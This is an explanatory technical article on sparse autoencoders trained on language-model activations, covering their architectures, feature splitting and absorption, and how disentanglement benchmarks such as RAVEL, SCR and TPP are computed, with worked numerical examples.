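# How sparse autoencoder disentanglement scores vary with layer, width and architecture

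## Sparse autoencoders and the choices that shape them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model. Each activation is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. The SAE rewrites it as a short list of active units from a dictionary of thousands, and researchers hope that each unit stands for one concept a person could name. Disentanglement scores test this. An experimenter changes a few units and checks whether one attribute in the model's answers changes, such as the country Paris is in, while others, such as the language its people speak, stay the same. The scores vary with the model layer the SAE is trained on, the size of the dictionary and the SAE's design.

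### Layers, the residual stream and neurons

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that appears in many SAE experiments, has 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and all the updates so far. This running sum is called the residual stream, and most of the SAEs discussed below take it as input at a single layer.

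The choice of layer matters because attention moves information between token positions. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) had Gemma-2-2B name the first letter of a word. Past layer 17, changes at the word's position had little effect on the answer, because attention had already moved the information about the letter to the final position, where the model produces its output. Intervening at the word's position in those later layers would fail however good the SAE was.

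*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each MLP neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Many neurons are hard to interpret because they fire on unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a model can represent far more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlaps do little damage as long as only a few concepts are active at once, but any single neuron then takes part in many concepts. An SAE is a second network, trained in an attempt to recover the concept directions that the model's own neurons don't isolate.

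Several papers have challenged that explanation. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that superposition was the wrong diagnosis for the early image model InceptionV1, and blames architectural problems that weak interpretability tools made worse. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAEs, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that they are predictable and can be described concisely. Part of the disagreement is over whether to look at the inputs a neuron fires on or the concepts it contributes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap accept that a neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs, but found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or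 fewer of the cases they sampled. These results weaken the original case for SAEs, but they leave open how to decompose the residual stream, where the outputs of many neurons are added together.

### The basic SAE

Write $x$ for one activation vector. The basic SAE has an encoder, which turns $x$ into a list $f$ of latent activations, and a decoder, which turns $f$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

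$$z = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(z), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Each entry of $f$ belongs to one latent, and a latent is active, or fires, when its entry is above zero. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the latent's direction. When the latent fires with strength 3, the decoder adds three times that direction to the reconstruction. The encoder therefore determines which inputs make a latent fire, while the decoder determines what the latent adds to the reconstruction, and the two may not match.

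Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f\|_1$$

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction. The L1 term, which is the sum of all latent activations, discourages the SAE from using many latents, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. It is a smooth substitute for the number of active latents, which would be the better quantity to penalise but changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient. With the L1 term alone, the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction. The standard remedy is to fix the length of each direction at one.

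An SAE is trained on activations without concept labels. Any meaning its latents have comes from training it to reconstruct each activation using only a few latents.

### Width, L0 and loss recovered

Width is the number of latents in the dictionary. It is normally much larger than the number of entries in $x$. For example, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) used 25,000 latents on a small model whose vectors have 768 entries. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of SAE quality, trained dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, written as 4k, 16k and 65k in the literature. It also evaluated dictionaries of up to a million latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind.

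L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. A lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Most work uses an L0 between 20 and 200, so in a 65k dictionary well under 1% of the latents are active on a typical token.

Loss recovered measures how much of the language model's performance survives when the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ takes the place of $x$ in the middle of a run. Performance here means cross-entropy loss on next-token prediction, where lower is better. With $H_{\text{orig}}$ for the loss of the intact model, $H^{*}$ for the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ for the loss when zeros replace the activation,

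$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^{*}-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0}$$

A perfect reconstruction gives 1, and an SAE that always outputs zeros gives 0.

*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reports that Gemma-7B has a loss of 2.5426 when intact and 19.5891 when the residual stream at layer 20 is zeroed. A hypothetical SAE that brings the loss to 2.80 at this layer would recover $(2.80-19.5891)/(2.5426-19.5891)$, or 98.5%, of the loss. Even with this high score, cross-entropy would be 0.26 higher than in the intact model. The model would therefore give the correct next token about 23% less probability (as a geometric average), which is a substantial drop in skill.

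The loss-recovered score makes an SAE look better than it is, because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any replacement looks good by comparison. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) report that their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, yet with it in place GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

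The baseline also varies between sites. A loss of 2.80 would count as 99.1% recovered at layer 13 of Gemma-7B but 97.4% at layer 27, only because zeroing raises the loss by different amounts at the two layers. At the MLP output of layer 20, where zeroing raises the loss only to 2.6881, the same loss would score below zero. Loss recovered is therefore a poor way to compare layers, though it is fair for comparing SAEs at the same site.

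A low L0 and accurate reconstruction together do not guarantee that an SAE has learned a good dictionary. For example, an SAE of unlimited width could achieve an L0 of 1 and perfect reconstruction by assigning a separate latent to every possible activation, but those latents would explain nothing about the activations.

### Deciding which latents fire

The L1 penalty is meant to penalise latents only for firing, but it also penalises how strongly they fire. This makes latents too weak whenever they fire, an error called shrinkage. For example, if a latent's correct strength is 10 and $\lambda = 2$, training minimises $(10-f)^2 + 2f$, which is smallest at $f = 9$. Several newer architectures were designed mainly to remove this error.

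The **gated** SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues computes two numbers for each latent, one for whether it fires and one for how strongly:

$$f_i = \begin{cases}\mathrm{ReLU}(z_i^{\text{mag}}) & \text{if } z_i^{\text{gate}} > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer shrinks the magnitudes. Because an on/off gate passes no gradient back, the training loss needs an extra term, which penalizes the error when the positive gate values are used for reconstruction through a frozen copy of the decoder. This increases the compute for each training step by about 50%. To save parameters, the gate and the magnitude share detection weights and differ only in scale and offset.

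**JumpReLU**, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, reaches a similar end with a single number per latent and a learned threshold $\theta_i$:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For example, a latent's encoder value $z$ might be around 4 when its concept is present and sometimes 0.3 when it is absent. A plain ReLU keeps the 0.3, which is a false positive. Lowering the encoder's offset by 0.5 removes the false positive but also reduces the 4 to 3.5. A threshold of 0.5 removes the false positive and leaves the 4 unchanged.

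JumpReLU SAEs also drop the L1 proxy and penalise the number of active latents directly. As noted above, a small change to a threshold usually doesn't change which latents are active, so the gradient is zero. To train the thresholds anyway, Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate how the average loss would respond to such a change, using activations within a narrow window around the threshold. A gated SAE with shared weights computes the same function as a JumpReLU SAE, but the two differ in how training finds the threshold.

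**TopK** SAEs drop the penalty. For each token, the encoder keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero, and the main loss is just the squared error. This fixes L0 at $k$, so there is no $\lambda$ to tune. Gao and colleagues brought this older idea to large language models. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their runs died, meaning they stopped firing altogether during training. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by choosing the starting weights carefully and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

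A fixed $k$ gives every token the same number of latents. **BatchTopK**, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), lets the number vary by keeping the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens. With 4,096 tokens and $k = 32$, it keeps 131,072 activations. These are spread very unevenly, and some tokens used a single latent while others used more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking so that a token's latents don't depend on the other tokens in its batch. The SAE is then a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents.

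**P-anneal** keeps the ReLU encoder but changes the sparsity penalty. Training starts with the L1 penalty and gradually lowers the exponent on each activation, which brings the penalty closer to a count of nonzero activations.

These differences affect how cleanly one can compare architectures. Karvonen and colleagues targeted L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 for every design, but experimenters can set L0 directly only in the TopK family. In the other designs, L0 depends on $\lambda$ and may differ somewhat from the target.

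### Feature splitting and feature absorption

The changes so far don't address a deeper problem, which arises because concepts form hierarchies. For example, every pig is a mammal. Suppose the language model has one direction for "mammal" and another for "pig", and text about pigs activates both.

A small dictionary may have room only for a "mammal" latent. In a larger one, training can replace it with separate latents for "pig", "dog", "whale" and so on, until no latent fires for mammals in general. This is called feature splitting, and it isn't always harmful. Chanin and colleagues found a dictionary with one latent for words beginning with a capital L and another for words beginning with a lowercase l, and a person can easily recognise the pair and use both. But splitting is a problem for anyone who wants to switch off "mammal" by intervening on, say, 20 latents, because they have to find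 all the specific latents and there may be more than 20.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Here the "mammal" latent remains and works on most examples, but it does not fire on pigs. The "pig" latent supplies the missing "mammal" component because its direction includes part of the "mammal" direction. The table compares this arrangement with the one a person would want, where $m$ and $p$ are the model's mammal and pig directions.

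| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "Mammal" latent fires on | all mammals | all mammals except pigs |
| Direction of the "mammal" latent | $m$ | $m$ |
| "Pig" latent fires on | pigs | pigs |
| Direction of the "pig" latent | $p$ | $p + m$ |
| Reconstruction of a pig token | $m + p$ | $m + p$ |
| Latents active on a pig token | 2 | 1 |

Both reconstructions are exact, so the two arrangements have the same squared error, but their sparsity penalties differ. Let $p_{11}$ be the share of tokens about pigs and $p_{10}$ the share about other mammals. Chanin and colleagues show that the expected penalty is $2p_{11} + p_{10}$ with separate latents and $p_{11} + p_{10}$ with full absorption. If 5 tokens in 100 concern pigs and 15 concern other mammals, the total penalty over those 100 tokens falls from 25 to 20. The penalty falls in proportion to the degree of absorption, so gradient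 descent can reduce it steadily from separate latents to full absorption.

Their proof allows the direction $p + m$ to be longer than one. If training fixes its length at one, the "pig" latent has to fire at about 1.41 to compensate, and the total rises to roughly 22, which is still below 25. The argument doesn't depend on the L1 penalty either. Under a TopK rule, using one fewer latent on pigs frees a slot for something else, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK SAEs too.

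They first noticed the effect in a Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 3. One latent fired on words beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction aligned with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the main latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" component. When they removed that component from the "short" latent, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling.

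Absorption harms disentanglement in two ways. Zeroing the "mammal" latent leaves the mammal information about pigs in place, while zeroing the "pig" latent removes "mammal" as well, even if the experimenter meant to remove only "pig". Sparsity also favours a related distortion that Bussmann and colleagues call feature composition, where a single "red triangle" latent replaces separate latents for the colour and the shape.

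A wider dictionary has more room for narrow latents of this kind. Adding latents is the natural way to capture missing concepts, but it also creates more opportunities for splitting and absorption.

### Matryoshka SAEs

The Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, goes after this incentive directly. Bussmann and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and choose a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the last of which is the full width. The first $m_1$ latents must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, then the first $m_2$ must do so, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The loss adds up all the errors:

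$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m_i}\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:m_i}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_i$ latents alone. (A further term, as in TopK, keeps latents from dying.) Nesting changes the loss and leaves open how latents become active; for Gemma-2-2B the authors combined it with BatchTopK.

In the pig example, if "mammal" is among the first $m_1$ latents and "pig" comes later, the smallest dictionary has to approximate $m + p$ on a pig token without a "pig" latent. Its squared error is 1 if "mammal" fires, because only $p$ is missing, and 2 if absorption has stopped "mammal" from firing on pigs, because both parts are missing. Absorption therefore adds to the loss on every pig token, which it doesn't do in an ordinary SAE. This encourages early latents to stay general, and later ones can specialise without absorbing the general features.

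Bussmann and colleagues tested the mechanism on artificial data with known features, arranged in a tree so that each child feature appeared only with its parent. In the ordinary SAE, as expected, parent latents failed to fire when certain children were present. In the Matryoshka SAE, parent latents fired whichever child was present, and the latent directions matched those of the true features with little overlap. The Matryoshka SAE's reconstruction is somewhat worse at the same L0, because latents that work well in the small dictionaries are not quite the best ones for the large dictionary.

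This protection against absorption is incomplete. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which builds on the method, states that nested training does not fully resolve the problems of SAEs. If "mammal" and "pig" both fall among the first $m_1$ latents, every reconstruction that includes one includes the other, so the loss no longer penalizes absorption between them. Drawing new sizes at random for each batch, as Bussmann and colleagues did with their artificial data, reduces this problem because a boundary then sometimes falls between the two latents.

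## How the scores are computed

Disentanglement scores differ in how the experimenter chooses and changes the latents, and in whether the effect is measured in the model's answers or only in the output of a small classifier.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention needs two prompts. The model first processes a source prompt, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and the experimenter records the values of some chosen features. The model then processes a base prompt, such as "Paris is in the country of", while the experimenter holds those features at the recorded values. If the answer changes from France to Japan, the features carry information about the country that the model uses. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, write the outcome as

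$$\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{M}, F, x, x') = \tau\big(\mathcal{M}_{F \leftarrow f'}(x)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $F$ the chosen features, $x$ the base prompt, $x'$ the source prompt and $f'$ the value of $F$ on the source prompt. The function $\tau$ picks out the token the model predicts. Many papers call this operation activation patching, a term that also covers replacing activations with zeros or noise.

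The features can be SAE latents, directions in activation space, or single entries of the activation vector. Papers on these benchmarks often call these entries "neurons", even when the vector comes from the residual stream rather than from inside an MLP.

Taking the values from a real prompt keeps each feature within its normal range. Multiplying a latent by ten instead might push the model into a state that no text produces, and its output would then be poor evidence of how it normally works. The combination of features can still be unusual, such as a city with Japan as its country and French as its language.

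### RAVEL on Paris and Tokyo

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) applies interchange interventions to facts. The full dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, and every entity has several attributes. Each of the 3,552 cities has a country, continent, language, timezone, latitude and longitude.

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues used a smaller version of RAVEL that covers the country, continent and language of cities and the country of birth, field and gender of Nobel Prize winners. They kept the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model was most accurate, because an intervention on a fact isn't a useful test if the model can't produce that fact in the first place. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used RAVEL to compare a new kind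 of SAE with older ones.

Suppose the target attribute is the country. The model processes "Paris is in the country of", and the SAE encodes the activation at the token "Paris" into a list of latent activations $f_b$. Encoding "Tokyo" in the source prompt gives a second list, $f_s$. (If a name has several tokens, the experimenter uses the last.) A mask then mixes the two lists. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, give the formula:

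$$f' = \big(1-\sigma(m/T)\big)\odot f_b + \sigma(m/T)\odot f_s$$

Here $m$ holds one trainable number per latent, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A latent takes its Tokyo value where the sigmoid is near 1 and keeps its Paris value where it is near 0. The decoder turns $f'$ back into an activation vector, which replaces the original vector at "Paris". The remaining layers then run as usual to produce the model's answer.

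A strict on/off mask would give no gradient, so training starts at temperature $T=1$, where every latent is a blend of its values on the two inputs, and gradually lowers $T$ to 0.0001. For example, a "Japan" latent might have the value 0 on Paris and 6 on Tokyo, with $m = 0.5$. At $T=1$ the sigmoid gives 0.62, so the latent takes the value 3.7. At $T=0.1$ it takes the value 5.96, and by the end of training it is effectively 6. A latent with $m=-0.5$ ends at its Paris value instead.

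Training adjusts $m$ so that the model gives the desired answers. With the country as the target, "Paris is in the country of" should now produce "Japan", while "People in Paris speak" should still produce "French". Huang and colleagues add the two kinds of error together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cause}} + \text{average of } \mathcal{L}_{\text{iso}} \text{ over the other attributes}$$

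Each term is the cross-entropy between the model's output and the desired answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained each mask on 7,000 examples, half of each kind, and tested it on 3,000 others.

In the original RAVEL experiments, Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the SAE latents and kept the latents to which it gave enough weight. But a latent can help a classifier predict an attribute such as country without affecting the model's answer. SAEBench instead follows Chaudhary and Geiger and selects latents with a mask trained on the model's answers, which should give an SAE a better chance of scoring well.

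The test yields two numbers. The cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to the source's value. The isolation score is the share of prompts about another attribute on which the answer keeps the base's value, averaged over the other attributes. The disentanglement score is their average:

$$\text{disentanglement} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{cause} + \text{isolation})$$

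Suppose an experimenter tests a country mask on 100 prompts about each attribute. The country changes as intended on 70 prompts, the language stays the same on 90 and the continent on 60. The cause score is then 0.70, the isolation score is $(0.90+0.60)/2 = 0.75$, and the disentanglement score is 0.725.

An appendix to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses the terms differently, with "disentangle" meaning to leave the other attribute unchanged and "isolation" meaning the combination of both tests. The paper's numbers still fit the definition above. For one Gemma Scope SAE, cause is 0.676, isolation is 0.736, and the disentanglement score is 0.706, the average of the other two.

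### What a RAVEL score of 0.5 means

An intervention that changes nothing has a cause score of 0, because the model's answer for Paris's country is still France. Its isolation score is 1, because the answers for language and continent are still French and Europe. The average is 0.5, so a score of 0.55 is only slightly better than no intervention.

The exact baseline depends on the pairs of entities. If the base is Paris and the source is Lyon, "France" counts as a success on the cause score even if the intervention changed nothing. Chaudhary and Geiger drew 1,600 pairs from 40 cities, enough to pair every city with all 40, including itself. They plotted the score of an empty intervention alongside their results, which is safer than assuming a baseline of 0.5.

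With an SAE, even an empty mask has an effect, because the decoder still replaces the real activation with a reconstruction. If the reconstruction is good, the model still answers questions about Paris correctly and the score stays near 0.5. If it is bad, the model may get the language and continent wrong too, and isolation falls. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a working SAE, so that each latent added the wrong direction, the RAVEL score dropped to 0.29.

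Replacing the whole vector doesn't give a high score either, because the model then treats Paris as Tokyo in every respect. The cause score should be near 1 and the isolation score near 0. In Huang and colleagues' experiments on Llama2-7B, replacing the whole vector scored 40.5% on the test split with unseen entities. They also found that intervening on more dimensions generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score.

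A perfect score may be impossible for some attributes. Huang and colleagues tried five supervised methods with different training objectives, and all five had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. Language and continent were easier to separate. If a model computes the language partly from the country, changing the country will also change the language, however good the SAE is.

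### Interchange intervention accuracy

RAVEL is one case of a more general test, which starts from a hypothesis about how the model solves a task. The experimenter writes the hypothesis as a causal model, which consists of a few variables and a rule for computing each one from the others. For two-digit addition, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, tested the procedure children learn at school. Its carry variable is 1 if the ones digits add up to ten or more, and 0 otherwise.

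Take $17+25$ as the base and $30+47$ as the source. The base has a carry of 1, because $7+5=12$, and the source has a carry of 0. Setting the carry to 0 in the causal model changes its answer to the base from 42 to 32. The experimenter then makes the matching change in the language model, giving the features that supposedly hold the carry the values they have on $30+47$. If the language model also answers 32, the pair counts as a success. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of successes over a set $\mathcal{D}$ of base and source pairs $(b,c)$:

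$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(b,c)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbf{1}\Big[\mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow X(c)}(b) = \mathcal{N}_{\Pi\leftarrow \Pi(c)}(b)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is the causal model, $X$ is its variable, $\mathcal{N}$ is the language model, and $\Pi$ denotes the features matched to $X$. The bracket is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

A high accuracy is good evidence only if the pairs rule out other explanations. Suppose the base is $17+75=92$ and the source is $11+71=82$. Without the carry, the causal model outputs 82, which is also the source's answer. Features that hold the tens digit of the answer would therefore pass this test. They would fail with the previous pair, where the source's answer is 77, because copying its tens digit would give 72 instead of 32.

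The choice of pairs also determines the score of an intervention that has no effect. Mueller and colleagues drew half their addition pairs at random, and in about half of those the carry is the same in both sums, so the correct result is no change. In the other half of the dataset, the carry always differs. An intervention with no effect would therefore score about 25%.

For RAVEL, the causal model looks up a city's country, continent and language and outputs the one the prompt is about. Setting its country variable to Japan changes only the answers to prompts about the country, so accuracy on those prompts is the cause score and accuracy on the rest is the isolation score. Mueller and colleagues made half of the base prompts about the target attribute, so accuracy over all of them weights cause and isolation equally, as the disentanglement score does.

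### Distributed alignment search

A low score could mean that the SAE learned a poor dictionary or that the model itself doesn't store the attributes separately. Distributed alignment search (DAS) helps to tell these apart because it learns the directions that best carry a given variable, rather than choosing from a fixed dictionary.

DAS first rotates the activation vector into a new set of coordinates. It swaps the first $k$ coordinates for their values on the source prompt, then rotates the vector back. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are the $k$ directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, the result is

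$$h' = h_b + UU^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations. The vector moves to the source's position along the chosen directions and stays where it was along all others.

As a two-dimensional example, let $h_b = (1,2)$ and $h_s = (4,1)$, and let the country be encoded along the single direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. The base has the value $0.6+1.6 = 2.2$ along this direction and the source has $2.4+0.8 = 3.2$. DAS therefore adds $1.0\times(0.6,0.8)$ to the base, which gives $(1.6, 2.8)$. Swapping individual entries could only produce $(4,2)$, $(1,1)$ or $(4,1)$, all of which also change the base along the perpendicular direction, where other attributes may be encoded.

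The directions start random, and training adjusts them to minimise the cross-entropy between the model's answer after the swap and the answer the causal model predicts. The experimenter sets $k$ in advance. Mueller and colleagues used 16 for the carry variable and an eighth of the number of residual stream dimensions for RAVEL. Huang and colleagues' multi-task version also trains on prompts about the other attributes, using the same combined loss as for the mask.

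Karvonen and colleagues trained such a rotation together with a mask and reached a disentanglement score of 0.87, the upper reference for SAEs in SAEBench. The rotation has many more trainable parameters than a mask alone, so they trained it for ten passes through the data instead of two. The score shows that linear directions in the model can separate these attributes well. An SAE could in principle match this score if its latents spanned the same directions.

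Longer training or a different method might beat this figure, and it applies only to SAEBench's version of the test. Huang and colleagues' multi-task DAS scored 60.1% on unseen entities and 65.6% on unseen prompt templates, but with a different model and the full range of entities and attributes.

### Spurious correlation removal

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced two scores that can be computed without answers from the language model. Both use linear probes, simple classifiers that take the model's activations as input. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) automates an earlier method called SHIFT, in which a person looked through the latents that influenced a classifier and switched off those irrelevant to its task.

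The experimenter first trains a probe to tell professors from nurses, using biographies of male professors and female nurses only. The probe can solve this task using either profession or gender, and it usually learns some of each. Its reliance on gender causes mistakes on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses. The experimenter then zeroes the latents most associated with gender and tests the probe again without retraining it. If those latents encode gender and little else, accuracy should rise.

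To find the latents, the experimenter trains a second probe to predict gender and gives each latent $a$ an attribution score:

$$I(a) = (d_a\cdot P)\,(\bar{a}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\text{neg}})$$

Here $d_a$ is the latent's decoder direction and $P$ is the weights of the gender probe, so the first factor measures how much one unit of the latent moves the probe's output. The second factor is the difference between the latent's average activation on texts of one gender and on texts of the other. For example, a latent with $d_a\cdot P = 0.5$ that averages 4 on biographies of women and 1 on those of men scores 1.5. A latent with $d_a\cdot P = 0.8$ that averages 3.0 and 2.9 scores only 0.08, because it activates almost equally on both. SCR ranks latents by absolute score, since latents for "male" and "female" must both be removed.

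The final score compares three accuracies on the balanced set:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy of the biased probe before any change, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after zeroing, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the profession. If these are 0.62, 0.78 and 0.94, SCR is $0.16/0.32 = 0.5$, so zeroing has closed half the accuracy gap between the biased probe and the oracle probe. The score is negative when zeroing lowers accuracy. If accuracy fell to 0.58, perhaps because the latents also carried information about the profession, SCR would be $-0.125$.

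SAEBench uses four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, where review sentiment replaces gender. The 2024 paper also tested a filter in which a language model checked whether the chosen latents were interpretable. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81, and SAEBench omits it.

### Targeted probe perturbation

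Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) works with any set of classes, whereas SCR needs data in which two labels can be made to coincide. SAEBench uses five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and, separately, five product categories. The experimenter trains a probe to distinguish each class from the rest, then zeroes the top latents for one class at a time and measures the accuracy of every probe. TPP ranks latents by the signed attribution score because it needs only those that count in favour of the class.

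Write $A_j$ for the accuracy of the probe for class $j$ before any change, and $A_{i,j}$ for its accuracy after zeroing the latents for class $i$. The score is the average drop for the targeted probes minus the average drop for the others:

$$\text{TPP} = \underset{i}{\text{mean}}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) \;-\; \underset{i\neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

An invented example with three classes shows the calculation. The entries are drops in accuracy.

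| Latents set to zero | Accountant probe | Dentist probe | Filmmaker probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | **0.20** | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Dentist | 0.02 | **0.30** | 0.00 |
| Filmmaker | 0.04 | 0.02 | **0.10** |

The targeted drops, in bold, average 0.20 and the six others average 0.02, so TPP is 0.18.

The formula printed in SAEBench has the opposite sign. It subtracts the old accuracy from the new one, so a drop is negative and this example would score $-0.18$. The formula in the 2024 paper has the same problem and takes maxima instead of means. However, the reported scores are positive, and both Chanin and *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describe the calculation as above, subtracting the drop in the other probes' accuracy from the drop in the target probe's accuracy.

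TPP isn't scaled the way SCR is, so a perfect score isn't 1. If half of a probe's test texts belong to its class, removing all information about the class lowers the probe's accuracy to about 0.5, so even an ideal SAE would score a little under 0.5. *The Signs Were Always There* notes that, because the score is a difference, methods that change the activations more tend to score higher. An SAE that causes accuracy drops of 0.30 and 0.10 scores five times as high as one that causes drops of 0.04 and 0.00, although its effect is less selective.

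SCR and TPP depend on how many latents the experimenter zeroes. Karvonen and colleagues tried 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500, and chose 20 for their main results because a person could still inspect that many by hand. Chanin treats 10 as the standard setting, so published scores aren't always directly comparable.

### How the choices affect the scores

The table sets the procedures side by side, including the version of RAVEL in MIB.

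| | RAVEL in SAEBench | RAVEL in MIB | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the latents | swap in values from another prompt | swap in values from another prompt | set to zero | set to zero |
| Choice of latents | trained mask | trained mask | top latents for the unwanted attribute | top latents for the class |
| Effect measured on | the model's answer | the model's answer | a biased probe | one probe per class |
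| Reconstruction error | left out | added back | added back | added back |
| Score for changing nothing | about 0.5 with good reconstruction | about 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing is a stricter test than swapping of whether a few latents hold all of a concept. If absorption has left part of the concept in other latents, a probe can still detect it there after the zeroing. An incomplete swap can still succeed, because strong "Japan" latents may be enough to change the answer even if some latents still encode France. Karvonen and colleagues give this as their reason for using zeroing in SCR and TPP.

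The advantage of reading the model's answer is that it shows the model uses the information. A probe may detect information in the activations that doesn't influence what the model writes. This affects comparisons between layers. At a layer where attention has already moved the facts about Paris to later tokens, the RAVEL score tends towards 0.5 whatever the quality of the SAE, but SCR and TPP can stay high if a probe can still detect the concept there.

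Probe-based scores are also much faster to compute. On a consumer graphics card, with 16k dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, RAVEL took 45 minutes per SAE after setup, compared with 6 minutes for SCR and 2 for TPP. SCR and TPP can reuse stored activations, whereas RAVEL has to run the language model for every intervention.

The way of choosing latents matters most for wide dictionaries. Training can fit a mask to all the latents at once, so it can select every latent that a concept has split into. Attribution rates each latent separately, and the experimenter keeps a fixed number of the top-rated ones. Splitting should therefore hurt SCR and TPP more directly than RAVEL. However, a good SCR or TPP score shows that a small group of latents is enough, which a good RAVEL score doesn't guarantee. Attribution also makes the result depend on the probe, and Chanin notes that the probe's training settings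 affect both SCR and TPP.

### The reconstruction error

An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly. The part it misses is the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$. After an experimenter has changed some latents, there are two ways to build the new activation:

$$x'_{\text{without}} = W_{\text{dec}}f' + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad x'_{\text{with}} = W_{\text{dec}}f' + b_{\text{dec}} + e$$

Since $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$, the second expression simplifies to $x'_{\text{with}} = x + W_{\text{dec}}(f'-f)$. This is the original activation plus the effect of the changed latents. If no latent changes, the activation doesn't change, even when the SAE reconstructs it poorly.

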